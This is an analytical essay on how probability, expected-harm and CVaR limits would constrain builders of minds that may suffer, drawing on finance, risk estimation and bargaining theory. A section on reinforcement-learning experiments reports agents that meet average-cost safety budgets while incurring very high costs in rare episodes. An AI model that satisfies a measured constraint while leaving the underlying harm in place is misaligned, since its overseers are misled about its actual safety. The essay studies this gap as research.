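Under the any-mind limit, the builder spends 3 units and prevents 45 of the 1,000,045 expected victims. Removing the small hazard costs 2 units per percentage point of probability, while removing the large one costs 200. Per expected victim prevented, however, the large hazard is cheaper to remove, at 0.00002 units compared with 0.2 for the small one.

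The cheapest plan would leave the large hazard in place even if removing it cost only 0.1 units. The builder has to remove both of the other hazards to get down to 0.1%, and the large hazard alone is then exactly at the limit.

Containing a disaster doesn't help meet the any-mind limit either. Suppose that, for 5 units, engineers could build barriers that hold the large hazard to 10,000 victims. The expected number of victims would fall to 55 and the CVaR to 5,500, so the builder would meet both of the other limits for a quarter of the cost of removing the hazard. But the probability of any victim would stay at 1%.

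The expectation and CVaR limits give the same result here because all the harm lies within the worst 1% of futures. Suppose the plan also put 90 minds below the threshold in every future. Removing the large hazard would then leave 135 expected victims and a CVaR of 4,590. That would meet the CVaR limit, but the builder would also have to remove the medium hazard to meet the expectation limit.

### An investor under a value-at-risk limit

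Economists have studied the same kind of behaviour in investors. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model someone who wants the highest expected utility from wealth W at a fixed date, but must keep the probability of ending below a floor F within ε. The investor chooses a level of wealth for each possible state of the economy, subject to

E[ξW] ≤ initial wealth and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − ε

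where ξ is the price today of one unit of wealth in a given state, divided by that state's probability. The price is high in bad states, because a promise to pay during a slump is worth more than an equally likely promise to pay during a boom.

The best strategy divides the states into three regions:

- In good states, the investor ends above the floor, with a little less than an unconstrained investor would have.
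- In intermediate states, the investor buys enough protection to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly ε, the investor buys no extra protection and wealth drops sharply.

The limit allows the investor to miss the floor with probability ε, and missing it saves the most money in the states where protection costs most. These states do not depend on the investor's wealth or tastes.

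The limit also makes losses in the worst states larger, because the investor pays for protection in the intermediate states by accepting less wealth in both the good and the worst states. In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, initial wealth is 1, the floor is 0.9 and ε is 1%. At the edge of the worst region, their formulas give an unconstrained investor about 0.45, while the constrained investor's wealth drops from 0.9 to about 0.40. Across the cases they tabulate, the limit makes losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger.

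Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead:

E[ξ(F − W)⁺] ≤ c

where (F − W)⁺ is the shortfall below the floor. The investor still misses the floor in the worst states, but buys partial protection there and ends up with more than an unconstrained investor. Losses in those states are often two to ten times larger under the value-at-risk limit than under this one, though for the more cautious investors the two can be almost equal.

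This limit adds up shortfalls below a floor, so it resembles a cap on the expected total depth, E[D], more than a cap on CVaR. A CVaR limit may work less well because it counts a unit of loss equally anywhere in the tail, so an investor can protect the cheaper part of the tail and leave the most expensive states exposed.

A builder can make the same mistake without any financial market. Suppose the builder in the three-hazard example has a safety budget of 20 units and, with no limit, would remove the large hazard to protect a billion flourishing minds, leaving 45 expected victims. An any-mind limit of 0.1% forces it to spend 3 units on the small and medium hazards, which leaves too little to remove the large one. A million expected victims then remain, so the suffering-focused party is worse off than it would have been without the limit.

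#### Gambling to avoid a breach

Basak and Shapiro's investor may hold more stock than an unconstrained one when the deadline is close and the outcome is still in doubt, in the hope of finishing above the floor. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that value-at-risk limits usually make markets less volatile and severe losses rarer. In very bad states, however, the constrained investors start to gamble, which in some cases makes extreme losses more likely. This problem is typically worse when ε is large.

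An engineer could face a similar temptation if a flaw were certain to put ten minds below the threshold, and a patch had a 10% chance of saving all ten and a 90% chance of spreading the torment to a million. The patch would lower the probability of a breach from 100% to 90% but raise the expected number of victims from 10 to 900,000. An engineer penalized only for the breach itself, whatever its size, would install it.

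### A trader who hardly minds larger losses

Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes losses more and more as they grow. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider a trader who does not. Such a trader might risk a bank's money knowing that the worst personal consequence is losing a job and a reputation. Their condition on the trader's utility u is that, for all large enough losses,

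u(x) > −c|x|^η, with η between 0 and 1.

If η is 1/2, for example, a loss 100 times larger may feel at most about ten times worse. A trader who is indifferent to further losses also meets the condition.

They prove that a limit on expected shortfall (CVaR) does not reduce the utility this trader can reach. The proof uses a very simple bet. The trader gains g with probability 1 − q and loses ℓ with a tiny probability q. The average result over the worst fraction β is exactly zero if

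ℓ = g(β − q)/q

With g at 100, β at 1% and q at one in a million, the loss is 999,900. The average over the worst 1% is still zero, because the trader gains 100 in nearly all of that 1%, which offsets the loss. If the trader's displeasure equals the square root of the loss, the possible loss subtracts about 0.001 from expected utility. Making both the gain and the loss ten times larger leaves the average at zero.

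The trader also has to pay for the bet. To do so, the trader puts the loss in the states with the highest prices, where a promise to pay raises the most money today. If state prices have no upper limit, as in the standard Black–Scholes model of option prices, the trader can raise enough to fund any gain by making q small enough. A value-at-risk limit is even weaker, so it does not restrain the trader either.

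In a shorter article, *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, Armstrong and Brigo mention a finding by Cuoco and colleagues that value-at-risk limits work better when firms recalculate them as new information arrives, but that finding concerns ordinary risk-averse investors.

The theorem assumes a complete market, in which people can buy or sell a payment in any state. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, drop this assumption and trace the limit's failure to positive homogeneity, which means that doubling a position doubles its measured risk. If a bet costs nothing, has no measured risk and might make a profit, the trader can multiply it indefinitely. Such bets are unrealistic at the 1% level in a market of normally distributed assets. In a test with options on the S&P 500 share index, whether such bets existed depended heavily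 on the probability model, and under some plausible heavy-tailed models the limit failed even at very small tail fractions.

Armstrong and Brigo's remedy is a limit that counts larger losses more than proportionally, such as a cap on the expected value of the loss raised to a power above 1. A welfare floor could similarly cap E[K²], which is about 10⁶ for design A, 10⁹ for B and 10¹⁵ for C. Because P(K > k) is at most E[K²]/k², a cap of 10⁶ would ensure that a design meets every limit in the earlier ladder. But E[K²] depends even more heavily than the mean on the assumed maximum.

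#### When losses have a maximum

Losses in Armstrong and Brigo's first model can grow without end, but a firm cannot lose more than it has. Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, study a firm that cares only about what is left for its owners after paying its debts. Without a limit, the firm gambles and ends with nothing in the worst states. A binding value-at-risk limit reduces the probability of default to the permitted level, but the firm still has nothing left for its creditors when it defaults. A limit on expected loss, of the kind that Basak and Shapiro recommended, leads to the same investments. Their remedy therefore works only if the investor cares how large a loss is.

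### When the growth-oriented party resembles the trader

Unlike the rogue trader, a party that values flourishing has some reason to fear large disasters, since a fault that torments a trillion minds also destroys a trillion flourishing lives. But if it counts only flourishing, a mind at −12 and a mind at −1,000,000 are equal losses to it, just as the owners of a failed firm lose the same amount whether its default is small or huge. It would try to limit how many minds fail, but would have no reason of its own to limit how badly they suffer. A suffering-focused party negotiating with it should therefore press for a limit based on D or on squared depths.

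Penalties can create the same indifference in a party with better values. If the agreement caps the fine for a breach, or ends the project after any breach, a builder that has already incurred the maximum penalty faces no further penalty for additional victims. Similarly, a builder that would not survive a large disaster loses nothing more if the disaster is larger.

Whether this indifference does harm depends on what the builder could save. One plausible case is a repair system that automatically sends the same correction to every mind. It could remove nearly all of the independent failures in design A, but a faulty correction would reach everyone. Even with a trillion minds at risk, a CVaR cap of 10,000 victims at 1% and an expectation cap of 100 victims would both allow this system if the probability of a faulty correction is at most 10⁻¹⁰. If universal repair were cheaper than separate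 repair systems, an indifferent builder would choose it and accept a tiny chance of total failure.

### Experiments with learning agents

Reinforcement learning experiments give some evidence of how a maximiser behaves under a limit. In these experiments, software agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can while keeping a measured cost within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested simulated robots that incurred a cost whenever they broke a safety rule, such as a speed limit, with a budget of 25 units per episode. They ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and compared its average cost with its CVaR over the worst 10%.

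Some agents met the limit on average cost but failed badly in the tail. On a task that involved pushing an object past hazards, one type of agent had an average cost of 20 but a CVaR of 204, even though it had been trained with a penalty on predicted CVaR. In another test, an agent stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, but its CVaR was 116 because its costs in the other episodes were so high.

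The closest comparison of the two kinds of limit used versions of one agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. The version penalized for average cost got a reward of 1,246 and had a CVaR of 0.5, while the version penalized for CVaR got 877 and had a CVaR of 1.0. Rewards varied widely between training runs, so this does not show that either penalty is better, but both kept CVaR far below 25. Standard agents trained to a stricter limit on average cost also had safe tails in some single runs, as expected, since an average cost of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 over the worst 10%.

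None of the methods Tetteh and Fleming tried kept the tail under control in navigation tasks with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints on one such task, the reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task. A growth-oriented party could face the same difficulty if creating minds at all exposes them to a shared fault. Tightening the limit might then stop growth before it made the worst futures safe.

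*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination. Of the 175 trained agents, 18 met the budget for average cost but exceeded it for CVaR over the worst 5%. The table compares a standard method that limits average cost with one that gives extra weight to the most costly episodes, both built on the same learning algorithm.

| Task | Reward, average-cost limit | Reward, tail-weighted | CVaR, average-cost limit | CVaR, tail-weighted |
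|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 18.75 | 17.10 | 2.013 | 0.053 |
| Button1 | 14.75 | 14.16 | 1.353 | 0.275 |
| Push1 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 1.332 | 0.284 |
| Hopper | 3,498 | 607 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Ant | 3,943 | 910 | 0.540 | 0.067 |

The tail-weighted agents had a much lower CVaR on every task. They gave up less than a tenth of the reward on Goal1 and Button1, but more than three quarters on Hopper and Ant. Their average costs were also much lower, so part of the difference is general caution. Hou and colleagues did not retune the methods against one another. Each agent had only 20 test episodes, so each CVaR is the cost of the worst episode.

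*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) used the same underlying algorithm and settings for all its methods. Among the constrained agents, the lowest average cost was 1.17. An agent with a CVaR limit had a higher average cost, 1.52, but the lowest collision rate of all, 1.7%.

These experiments support checking the tail separately, whichever limit the parties adopt. They are weaker evidence that a CVaR limit produces safer behaviour than a strict limit on the average. They also concern harms common enough to appear in a hundred trials, unlike a fault with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

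### Which assumptions carry over from finance

The part of Basak and Shapiro's argument that applies most easily here is that someone with a limited budget will leave risks where the limit does not count them. The three-hazard example requires only hazards that differ in probability, size and cost, not a market.

An investor in a complete market can buy a payment in one state and nothing in the next, and so can use up an allowance exactly. A builder will find it harder to exploit a limit so precisely, because a safety measure such as a barrier or a backup covers a whole group of futures, including some that the builder might have preferred to neglect.

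In finance, protection against the worst outcomes costs the most, because money is scarce when they happen. This need not hold for engineered minds. A hidden flaw in shared code may be very hard to find, but running several independent versions might be a fairly cheap way to keep any one flaw from affecting every mind. Where protection against the largest disasters is cheap, a cap on E[K] or on CVaR works well, because the builder can meet it by protecting against those disasters first.

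Armstrong and Brigo's trader raises money by promising to pay out in terrible states of the world. A builder cannot sell a promise that minds will suffer, and neglecting a hazard saves only what protection would have cost. Hardware also limits how far a builder can scale up a plan. The unlimited gains in Armstrong and Brigo's theorem therefore do not carry over, but a builder can still be indifferent to the size of a disaster.

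The theorem also relies on gains offsetting losses within the tail, and the parties can choose whether to allow that. K, D and S are never negative, so a future without victims adds zero to the tail average and cannot offset a disaster. If the trader's bet carried a one-in-a-million chance of 999,900 units of suffering, the CVaR of S at 1% would be about 100, and a bet ten times larger would raise it to about 1,000. But if the parties applied CVaR to net welfare, flourishing minus suffering, the growth-oriented party could use the trader's method. A plan with 100 units of net flourishing in almost every future and a one-in-a-million chance of 999,900 units of net suffering would have a tail average of zero, even at a thousand times the size.

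## What evidence could show that a limit is met

Part of the evidence that a plan meets its limit comes from counting. If a billion minds of one design are already running, inspectors can record how many have fallen below the threshold, provided they can recognise extreme suffering. Counting cannot establish the probability that a hidden flaw will torment every mind at once, because there is only one future to observe. People have to judge that probability from what they know about the code, the hardware and the builders.

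*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that such judgements are unavoidable in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger also had no large statistical trials to draw on. That is a good reason to use experts' rough probabilities, but it doesn't justify trusting an estimate as low as 10⁻⁹.

### Counting failures

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out only death rates above about 3%.

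For a trillion minds that fail independently, an any-mind cap of 10⁻³ requires a rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ per mind. Showing this by counting failures would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials, three thousand times as many minds as the plan would create. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻¹⁵, the test itself would have a 95% chance of putting at least one mind in torment.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that 3/n is a pessimistic estimate, and that combining several such estimates makes the result more pessimistic still. Suppose engineers test 1,000 components n times each and see no failures. Adding the separate limits gives 3,000/n for the sum of the failure rates. Pooling the results supports a limit of 3/n for the same sum, though this better calculation doesn't make up for a lack of trials.

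The trials also have to be independent. A year in which a trillion minds run safely gives a great deal of evidence about random memory corruption, but it may count as only one trial for a flaw in their shared code that some rare event would trigger. A century without such a failure would support only the claim that its annual probability is below about 3%.

Aircraft software raised the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. They also argued that experiments cannot show that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Running several versions of the minds' code may still protect well against shared faults, but nobody could measure how well. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and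 Strigini return to the question after twenty years and describe how testing, redundancy and good engineering practice each reach limits as requirements become stricter. Combining them helps but does not solve the problem.

Some methods need fewer trials to estimate the probability of a rare event. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models give harmful answers by sampling from versions altered to give such answers more often, then reweighting the results to correct for the alteration. They could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to another. Applying the method to minds that can suffer would also mean deliberately building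 minds prone to torment, which a suffering-focused party would probably refuse.

Inspectors could save effort by not checking every settlement separately. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies tests of whether a program treats many groups equally well. A test for the single worst-served group needs a number of samples proportional to the number of groups, while a test based on CVaR across groups needs at most about the square root of the number of groups. For a million settlements, ignoring constant factors, that means roughly a thousand samples instead of a million. The CVaR test needs fewer samples because it tolerates problems in a small share of groups, so it could miss a single settlement in torment.

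### When the safety analysis is wrong

Since counting cannot reach the lowest probabilities, builders will rely on an argument that their design is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we need is

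P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over 10⁻⁶, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

One in a thousand is not an especially harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Careful work in physics can go wrong too. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put one danger below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument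 with about 30 steps. A 10⁻⁴ chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than the analysis had assumed. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

The possibility of error affects the three kinds of limit very differently. Suppose there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that the safety analysis for a trillion minds is wrong, and that each mind would then have a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. The error can add at most 10⁻⁴ to the probability of any victim, but it adds 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 10¹² = 10⁶ expected victims. For design C, the figures are:

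| Measure | If the analysis is certainly right | Allowing for error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any victim | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected victims | 1,000 | about 1 million |
| CVaR of K over the worst 1% of futures | 100,000 | about 100 million |

The table assumes that the minds fail separately if the analysis is wrong. If they instead all fail together with a probability of 1%, the error adds only 10⁻⁶ to the probability that there is any victim, and the other two figures stay the same.

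Design C still meets an any-mind cap of 10⁻³ after this correction, so the builder has little reason to improve the analysis. An expectation limit is much harder to meet. To keep the error from adding more than 1,000 expected victims, the builder would have to show that, on average, no more than one mind in 100,000 would fail even if the analysis were wrong. Ord and colleagues reach a similar result for the Large Hadron Collider. If 1,000 expected deaths were acceptable and the safety report had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a probability that low.

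Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in a tiny risk estimate probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. The risks of dropping and not dropping the pencil cancel out, because nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The objection is weaker for a plan to run a trillion minds on shared code, because it is easy to see how a flaw would spread.

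The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent analyses each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, both are wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, and the error adds only 100 expected victims in the example. A report on the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach, arguing that any black holes would decay quickly, that any that did not decay would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars. Analyses of engineered minds will be harder to make independent, because most will depend on the same theory of what makes a mind suffer.

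Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common disasters. If the builder's model predicts one small failure a year and inspectors find twenty, the inspectors should not trust the model's figure for the largest failure.

### Why samples understate the worst outcomes

Accurate records of past harm can still mislead. When harm has a heavy-tailed distribution, much of the mean comes from outcomes so rare that a typical sample contains none of them. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates that for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.15, more than 90% of outcomes are better than the mean. Sample averages are still correct on average, but only because a few samples include an enormous disaster.

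Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, derives the share of the mean that lies beyond the largest observation. For n observations from a Pareto distribution with tail index α, this share averages n^(1/α − 1) × Γ(2 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function and the factor Γ(2 − 1/α) is close to 1.

| Tail index α | Share of the mean beyond 1,000 observations | Beyond 1,000,000 observations |
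|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| 1.1 | 51% | 27% |

With a tail index of 1.1, a thousand times as much data only halves the hidden share. For deaths in war, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true mean was almost three times the sample mean when they included smaller conflicts.

CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because it depends on fewer observations. A sample of 10,000 futures contains 100 from the worst 1% and 10 from the worst 0.1%. The usual method replaces the expectation in the CVaR formula with the sample average. Hu shows that the method's error with n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the variance is finite, but a Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if its index is above 2.

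#### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate outcomes beyond the data. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, explain the standard approach. The analyst picks a high level u and looks only at outcomes above it. For almost all common distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. For heavy tails, ξ is 1/α. If ξ is below 1, the estimate is

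CVaR_β(S) ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(S > u)/β

Suppose 10% of outcomes exceed u = 10, σ is 5 and β is 0.1%. The estimated CVaR is 200 if ξ is 0.5, and about 1,250 if ξ is 0.8. An analyst with 50 observations above u could easily misestimate ξ by 0.3. Lowering u would provide more data, but the approximation is less accurate there, which biases the estimate. Troop and colleagues correct for much of this bias, so analysts can use a lower u.

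Some evidence suggests that extrapolation can work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test questions to forecast how often language models would show behaviours that had not appeared in the tests, with good results. The results depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A rival method that assumed a lognormal distribution moderately underestimated the extremes and severely underestimated how often the behaviours occurred.

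Extrapolation assumes that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as smaller ones. This is plausible if a bad update can reach ten minds, a thousand or a million. It is much less plausible for design C, where the danger is a single flaw that harms either nobody or everyone, because small failures with other causes provide almost no information about that flaw.

If the largest possible loss is known, we can avoid assumptions about the shape of the tail. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that turn test data into guarantees on expected loss, value-at-risk and CVaR. But these guarantees can be very weak. If a million independent simulated futures contain no victims, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the probability of any victims. If a future could have as many as a trillion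 victims, the same data limit expected victims only to 3 million and CVaR at 1% only to 300 million. These limits also depend on the simulation being right.

### Scoring a forecast against what happens

Inspectors may want to reward honest forecasts. A common method is to apply a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and is lowest in expectation when the forecaster reports the true value. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if such a penalty exists. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a penalty. Value-at-risk is also elicitable. At the 1% level, the penalty could be 0.99 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls short.

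Gneiting proved in 2011 that CVaR is not elicitable. As *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains, his proof uses the fact that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must have that value too. CVaR lacks this property. Suppose one plan is certain to have 100 victims, and another has 200 victims with probability 0.5% and otherwise none. Both have a CVaR of 100 at the 1% level. If a coin toss decides between the plans, the worst 1% of probability consists of 0.25% with 200 victims and 0.75% with 100, so CVaR is 125. A penalty that made 100 the best forecast for each plan would also make 100 the best forecast for the coin toss, when the correct value is 125.

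The solution is to ask forecasters for both value-at-risk and CVaR. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) gives penalties that are lowest on average when a forecaster reports both correctly. This fits the formula for CVaR, in which the best cut-off t is the value-at-risk. Once t is known, only an ordinary average remains.

Elicitability matters for comparing forecasts, but inspectors can test a single model without it. Fissler and colleagues warn that a simplistic model can pass such a test even when a better one is available. They suggest that regulators could require a bank to show that its model does better than a standard one, much as a drug company may have to show that a new medicine works better than an old one. Regulators could require the same of builders under a welfare floor. The comparison would work for small failures,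 since 10,000 independent settlement-years contain about 100 in the worst 1%. No scoring method would help with a fault that has an annual probability of 10⁻⁹, because the outcomes needed to score the forecasts would almost never occur.

#### How bank regulators handled it

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, faced this problem when it moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall (CVaR). It based capital requirements on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes but kept value-at-risk for checking banks' models. Supervisors count the days on which losses exceed the 1% value-at-risk and use that count to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A correct model should produce two or three such days in a 250-day trading year.

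*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes counting the days on which losses exceed each of several levels of value-at-risk. Because CVaR is the average of value-at-risk over the tail, checking several points in the tail indirectly checks CVaR. This is sensible for a bank whose losses vary smoothly, but it could fail badly for a welfare floor. For example, Design B has a value-at-risk of zero at 1%, 0.75%, 0.5% and 0.25%, but its CVaR at 1% is 100,000.

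More than a decade after the committee proposed the change, major jurisdictions have still not agreed on when and how to apply it. The rules were due to apply fully in the European Union from January 2027 (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). In June 2026, the European Commission announced a temporary regime that would run until the end of 2029 unless EU governments or the European Parliament vetoed it within six months. The Commission wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do. The American proposal had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). The temporary relief did little to encourage European banks to use their own models, according to Bautzer (*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, 2026). In early December, the Commission was still settling permanent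 changes (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026). A welfare floor would meet the same difficulty if builders in one place feared that builders elsewhere would face a looser rule.

### Checking the same limit at a later date

The parties also have to decide when to calculate CVaR, because new information can change the result. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) calls a method consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage. CVaR can violate this condition. The following example adapts one from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021).

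Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of appearing, and nobody suffers if it doesn't. If it does, the builder can either pause the affected minds, which will certainly leave 2,000 victims, or attempt a repair. The repair has a 99% chance of leaving 1,000 victims and a 1% chance of leaving 31,000.

| CVaR of K over the worst 1% | Repair | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated at signing | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| Calculated after the flaw appears | 31,000 | 2,000 |

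When the parties sign the agreement, the worst 1% of outcomes are those in which the flaw appears, so CVaR is the average number of victims if it appears. Once the flaw has appeared, CVaR is the average over only the worst 1% of what could happen next. A cap of 10,000 would therefore allow the repair at signing but forbid it by the time the builder needs it. The builder would then have to pause the minds, which leaves 700 more victims on average than the repair would.

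One remedy is to keep the calculation made when the agreement was signed and adjust the tail fraction, β, as events unfold. Here β would rise from 1% to 100% once the flaw appeared, so the builder would compare plain averages and choose the repair. A suffering-focused party may find it hard to accept that the agreement becomes less cautious just when things have gone wrong.

The parties could instead apply CVaR at each stage to the CVaR values of the next stage. The repair then counts as 31,000 victims from the beginning, so the cap forbids it at both dates. But each added stage makes the measure more cautious, because the worst 1% of the worst 1% has a probability of only one in 10,000. In a version of Gagne and Dayan's example, someone using this method would accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

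Repair has 13 expected victims at signing and 1,300 after the flaw appears, while pausing has 20 and then 2,000. Repair has fewer at both dates, but both options would meet a cap of 100 only at signing. Whichever measure the parties choose, they need to set the date of the calculation and agree in advance on what the builder must do if a flaw appears.

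## Which limits a suffering-focused party could endorse

A suffering-focused party might accept a limit because it thinks the limit measures the right thing, or only because the limit is better than no agreement. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) cites a similar distinction from John Rawls. People with different moral views form an "overlapping consensus" when they support an arrangement for what each considers the right reasons, and a "modus vivendi" when they support it because it happens to serve their separate aims.

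A limit consists of a measure and a number. Almost any suffering-focused party would want a lower number, so few could endorse a particular number as correct. These parties disagree mainly about the measure.

### Signing an imperfect limit

Ord's main example is a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but does not think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

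Ord scores each possible arrangement on each party's moral view and marks one as the default, which is what happens if they make no deal. Parties who bargain freely will agree only to arrangements they both prefer to the default. Tomasik estimates the default's value in a contest for power. If victory is worth 100 to a party and it would win with probability p, it should reject any deal worth less than 100p.

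Suppose that, without an agreement, the suffering-focused party has a 10% chance of blocking the project. If it fails, the growth-oriented party will build a trillion minds with no floor, using a careless version of design A that puts about 100,000 of them below the threshold. The no-deal baseline is then 90,000 expected victims. A party that minimises expected victims should sign any agreement expected to leave fewer than that, even though it would prefer none.

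Without a deal, the growth-oriented party expects 90% of the growth it wants, so it can accept a floor that requires it to give up less than 10% of that growth. The table assumes that each tenfold reduction in victims requires giving up 2% of the growth it wants.

| Cap on expected victims | Growth given up | Victims avoided, compared with no deal | Growth gained, compared with no deal | Product of the two gains |
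|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 80,000 | 8 points | 640,000 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89,000 | 6 points | 534,000 |
| 100 | 6% | 89,900 | 4 points | 359,600 |
| 10 | 8% | 89,990 | 2 points | 179,980 |
| 1 | 10% | 89,999 | 0 points | 0 |

Both parties gain from each of the first four caps. The Nash bargaining solution, which Tomasik discusses along with some alternatives, is one way to choose between them. It selects the cap with the largest product of gains, which in this table is the loosest of the four. The suffering-focused party could offer something in exchange for a stricter cap. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could give up stars and planets they would have had some chance of controlling, in return for others using algorithms that do not suffer.

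A suffering-focused party should refuse some limits, even if that means having no deal. In the earlier example with three hazards, the cheapest way to meet an any-mind limit of 0.1% left a million expected victims. If the party had a 10% chance of blocking that project, and the builder would otherwise leave all three hazards in place, having no deal would leave about 900,000 expected victims. The party would therefore do better to refuse the any-mind limit. It should accept the expectation or CVaR limit from the same example, since either would leave only 45 expected victims.

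To make this comparison, the party has to estimate what would happen without a deal, which Ord considers a serious practical problem. Victoria has to trust that Paul will keep his promise and that he was not about to become a vegetarian anyway. The growth-oriented party also has its own reasons to prevent disasters that would destroy flourishing minds, so it might have installed some of the safeguards anyway. Bargaining can also reward bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and a builder could announce a reckless design for the same reason.

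The growth-oriented party also has a reason for distrust. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a party should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and its reputation would not suffer. To discourage this, each side could put money into escrow and forfeit it if it broke the agreement.

The baseline may change over time. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a great deal, so he would not compromise early for small concessions. A suffering-focused party gaining support might also prefer to wait, but only if the other side has not started building.

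### Suffering weighed by its total

A party that weighs suffering by its total can endorse a limit on E[S], because E[S] is what it wants to reduce. It could not endorse a cap on E[D] in the same way, because a trillion minds that each spend an hour at −4 add 4 × 10¹² to S and nothing to D.

A suffering-focused party could still sign a cap on the CVaR of S, even though it sees no reason to count suffering more heavily in worse futures. CVaR is never lower than the expectation, so capping it at c also keeps expected suffering at or below c. The party gains if c is below the suffering it expects without a deal. An any-mind limit doesn't cap expected suffering, because the suffering in a breach could be any size.

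### Lexical priority for extreme suffering

For a party with a lexical view, the closest match is a cap on E[K], or on E[D] if the party thinks worse torment matters more. The any-mind limit is a worse match, though it sounds more absolute, because it does not depend on the number of victims and Huemer's argument about repeated decisions counts against it.

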